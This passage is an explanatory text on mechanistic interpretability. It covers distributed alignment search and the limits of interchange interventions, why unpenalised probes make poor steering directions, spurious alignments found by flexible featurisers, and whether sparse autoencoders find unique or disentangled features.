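
This swap fails because each code mixes p and q. The codes are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q. If we swap the p coordinate and then rotate by 20 degrees again, the codes sum to 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

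A *featuriser* is a map, like this rotation, that translates a representation into the features on which an intervention acts. *Distributed alignment search* learns one:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
3. Start with a random rotation of that layer's codes.
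4. Rotate the representations of a base and a source, copy k of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
5. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.
6. Adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the need to choose k by hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that can replace the rotation with any learnable invertible map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies alignment search as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher proposes the algorithm first and then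 looks for it in the network.

Geiger and colleagues tested a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They tried three algorithms on a network with 16 codes per layer. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
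| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search over groups of individual codes, without a rotation, reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm.

A perfect score does not show that the network has already computed the variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as whether being in a taxi implies being in a car. They found a perfect alignment for the variable "the first word implies the second". But a second rotation split the same subspace almost perfectly into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second. The network had apparently stored the two words, which would explain the perfect alignment, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

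### What swaps cannot distinguish

Swapping a width has the same effect as swapping its logarithm, since either way the base gets the source's width. So if the featuriser is allowed to take logarithms, interchange interventions cannot show whether a network uses width or its logarithm.

Intervention results can also fit both descriptions of a rectangle. Suppose a network has the codes log w and log h and outputs the area. The base input is a rectangle 8 wide and 2 high, and the source input is a 3-by-3 square.

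| Swapped | Kept | Resulting rectangle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Height | 3 by 2 | 6 |
| Height | Width | 8 by 3 | 24 |
| Area | Aspect ratio | 6 by 1.5 | 9 |
| Aspect ratio | Area | 4 by 4 | 16 |

An algorithm that stores width and height predicts the first two outputs, and one that stores area and aspect ratio predicts the last two. A rotation can align either algorithm perfectly with the network. Swapping the aspect ratio never changes the output, which shows that the later layers depend only on the area. A probe on these codes could not show this. If the output also depended on the aspect ratio, the swaps might give no reason to prefer either description.

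Now suppose the codes are w and h themselves. No rotation then gives area its own coordinate because, for any weighted sum of w and h, two rectangles can have the same sum but different areas. A featuriser that takes logarithms before rotating would again give a perfect score. The score for area therefore depends on which featurisers the researcher allows.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes a match between an algorithm and groups of coordinates, and studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it.

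### Why unpenalised probes fail under intervention

Researchers often use a probe's weights as the direction in which to change the codes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tests how well this works when the probe is fitted by ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, and by ridge regression. It compares both with alignment search, which learns its directions from the effects of interventions.

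Emneby and colleagues used two networks. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the target was the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The second was Llama-2-7B, which completed "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people, and the target was the birth year. For Llama, they swapped the component of the representation along each direction between two people. They then measured the squared difference between the decade the model predicted and the birth decade of the person whose component was swapped in.

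| Network | Direction from | Probe error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
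| | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Llama's birth-year target has variance 1, so the probe errors correspond to R² values of 0.93, 0.75 and 0.31. Intervening on the direction with the best R² had no useful effect, since the error was 13.7 with or without the intervention.

Testing a probe on new data does not reliably show whether its direction affects the output. In Llama, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge error hardly changed. But in the small transformer, the least-squares probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, even though its direction had almost no effect on the output.

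The explanation comes from the formula for the weights. Along each principal component of the codes,

weight = covariance with target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the ridge penalty (0 for least squares) and n is the number of examples. Suppose the target has variance 1, and there are two uncorrelated codes. The network uses the first, which has variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the target. It ignores the second, which has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001.

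| Probe | Weight on first code | Weight on second code |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.9 | 10 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The second code adds only 0.01 to R², but it has 99% of the squared weight in the least-squares probe. A swap along that probe's direction moves the first code by about 1% of the difference between base and source, so the output barely changes. A swap along the ridge probe's direction moves the first code by about 99% of the difference.

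The penalty is not affine-invariant, but neither is this kind of intervention. If we multiply the second code by 100, its least-squares weight falls from 10 to 0.1. The probe's predictions stay the same, but a swap along its weights now works almost perfectly. Yao and colleagues warned against this confusion between weights that read a variable and movements that change it.

Under a change of variables, the covariances between the codes and the target transform as a movement does, unlike the weights. In the example, multiplying the second code by 100 raises its covariance with the target from 0.001 to 0.1. As the penalty grows, the ridge weights become proportional to these covariances, which may partly explain why ridge probes give better directions for interventions.

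In Llama, however, the intervention error eventually rose again as the penalty grew, so a large penalty is not always best. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty with the lowest intervention error, so causal data helped select the ridge probes, but only from among directions that had been fitted to predict the target. The ridge probe gave little weight to Llama's first principal component, whose variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so the probe was not simply following the largest variance.

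In Llama, even alignment search only halved the intervention error. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A variance this small may be little more than rounding error, which would make that network an extreme case.

### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

Alignment search normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the featuriser can be any invertible function, one can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

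- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs have different representations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output results from at least one representation.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the featuriser can work as a lookup table. Because each input has its own representation, the featuriser can give each input its own feature values. A swap produces a new combination of features, which the featuriser can translate into any unused representation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption ensures that such a representation exists. Pimentel and colleagues similarly showed that an unrestricted probe finds as much information in BERT's vectors as in the raw sentence.

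The theorem guarantees only that a suitable featuriser exists, but in the experiments training often found one. Sutter and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear featuriser, the alignment was perfect even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the task with two pairs of objects, the nonlinear featuriser also removed the difference between layers, so the poor scores for layers 2 and 3 in the earlier table are partly due to the restriction to rotations.

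A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore includes an assumption about how the network encodes variables. For example, "This network computes whether each pair matches" is incomplete without a restriction such as "and stores the answer in a linear subspace".

### Ways to restrict the featuriser

One could require the featuriser to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with a different set, its accuracy was low. It had passed the ordinary test, which used new sentences with familiar names. Generalisation is a useful check, but the researcher has to choose what should be new, as with probes and rival variables.

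One could also prefer simple featurisers. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer featuriser gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. Featurisers with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that simple featurisers reveal more about what a network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy, and even a linear featuriser sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. A featuriser's simplicity also depends on the choice of coordinates, as does the simplicity of the formula for a rectangle's area.

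The best reason for a linear restriction, as for linear probes, is that attention heads and the output layer read representations through linear maps. This reason is less convincing when the representation feeds into a nonlinear block. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but reports no known nonlinear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

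Linearity alone does not rule out false alignments either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a code for gender to a language model without connecting it to any later layer. A featuriser can combine this code with the one that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the number code is −0.5 for "man" and "woman" and +0.5 for plural nouns, and the gender code is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A featuriser that rotates these codes by 45 degrees gives a feature that mixes both equally. Swapping this feature from "woman" into "man" adds 1 to each code. The number code becomes +0.5, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, although no later layer uses the gender code. The two words differ only in their gender code, and the swap changes the number code only because the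 featuriser mixes the two codes.

Sutter and colleagues report that alignment search found such features in real models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, when it used linear featurisers, which are slightly more flexible than rotations. In the example, setting the gender code to 0 would expose the error, because the verb would stay the same. Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that an intervention can act through parts of a representation that normally have no effect. Wu and colleagues replied that this is not necessarily a problem.

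### Features that look separate but overlap when steered

If each feature predicts only one concept, one might expect that changing a feature would change only its concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They extracted features from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, and used linear probes as a supervised comparison.

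The autoencoders' features had high DCI-ES scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness, because each concept was spread over several features. A probe typically needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy. The probes matched the concepts better than the features did, as measured by MCC, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

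Mueller and colleagues then *steered* the models. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they took the autoencoder feature that correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest normal value. A probe on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. From these changes they calculated two ratios:

- *Selectivity* is a feature's effect on its own concept, divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts.
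- *Independence* is the effect on a concept of its own feature, divided by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' features.

The table gives the averages when the training data had only weak correlations between concepts.

| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia / Gemma | Independence, Pythia / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.50 |

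With a selectivity of 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine values of other concepts, so the average unintended effect is about half as large as the intended one. Even this average is much larger than high disentanglement would suggest.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the combined effect with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can therefore have nearly additive effects, even though each one changes several concepts.

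The difference between reading a variable and changing it may again explain the gap. DCI disentanglement measures what one can predict from a feature, while steering depends on how later layers respond to it. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. However, the experiment covered only four concepts, and it used another probe, rather than the text the models wrote, to measure the effects of steering.

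### Do sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features?

The choice of features would be less arbitrary if sparse autoencoders always found the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no feature splits into simpler ones. They compared autoencoders of different sizes, mainly on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

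The test for completeness was to add features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the smaller one reconstructed the representation better, the new feature had supplied missing information. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768 features, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features usually improved the reconstruction.

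Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their features are often not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the output directions of a large autoencoder's 49,152 features, to describe each feature as a combination of simpler ones. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These combinations explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial.

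The preference for sparsity helps explain why autoencoders combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can give each colour and each shape its own feature, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, it can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. The second description is sparser, but it doesn't show that colour and shape vary separately.

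The size of the autoencoder can therefore change a disentanglement score even when the network stays the same. If the factors are colour and shape, and the probes use all relevant features equally, the disentanglement score D is 1 for the six features and 0 for the nine. The score is 0 for the nine because each of them matters equally for both factors.

Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes but did not compare repeated training runs at the same size, and they studied only two language models. They are unsure whether a canonical set of features exists, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.
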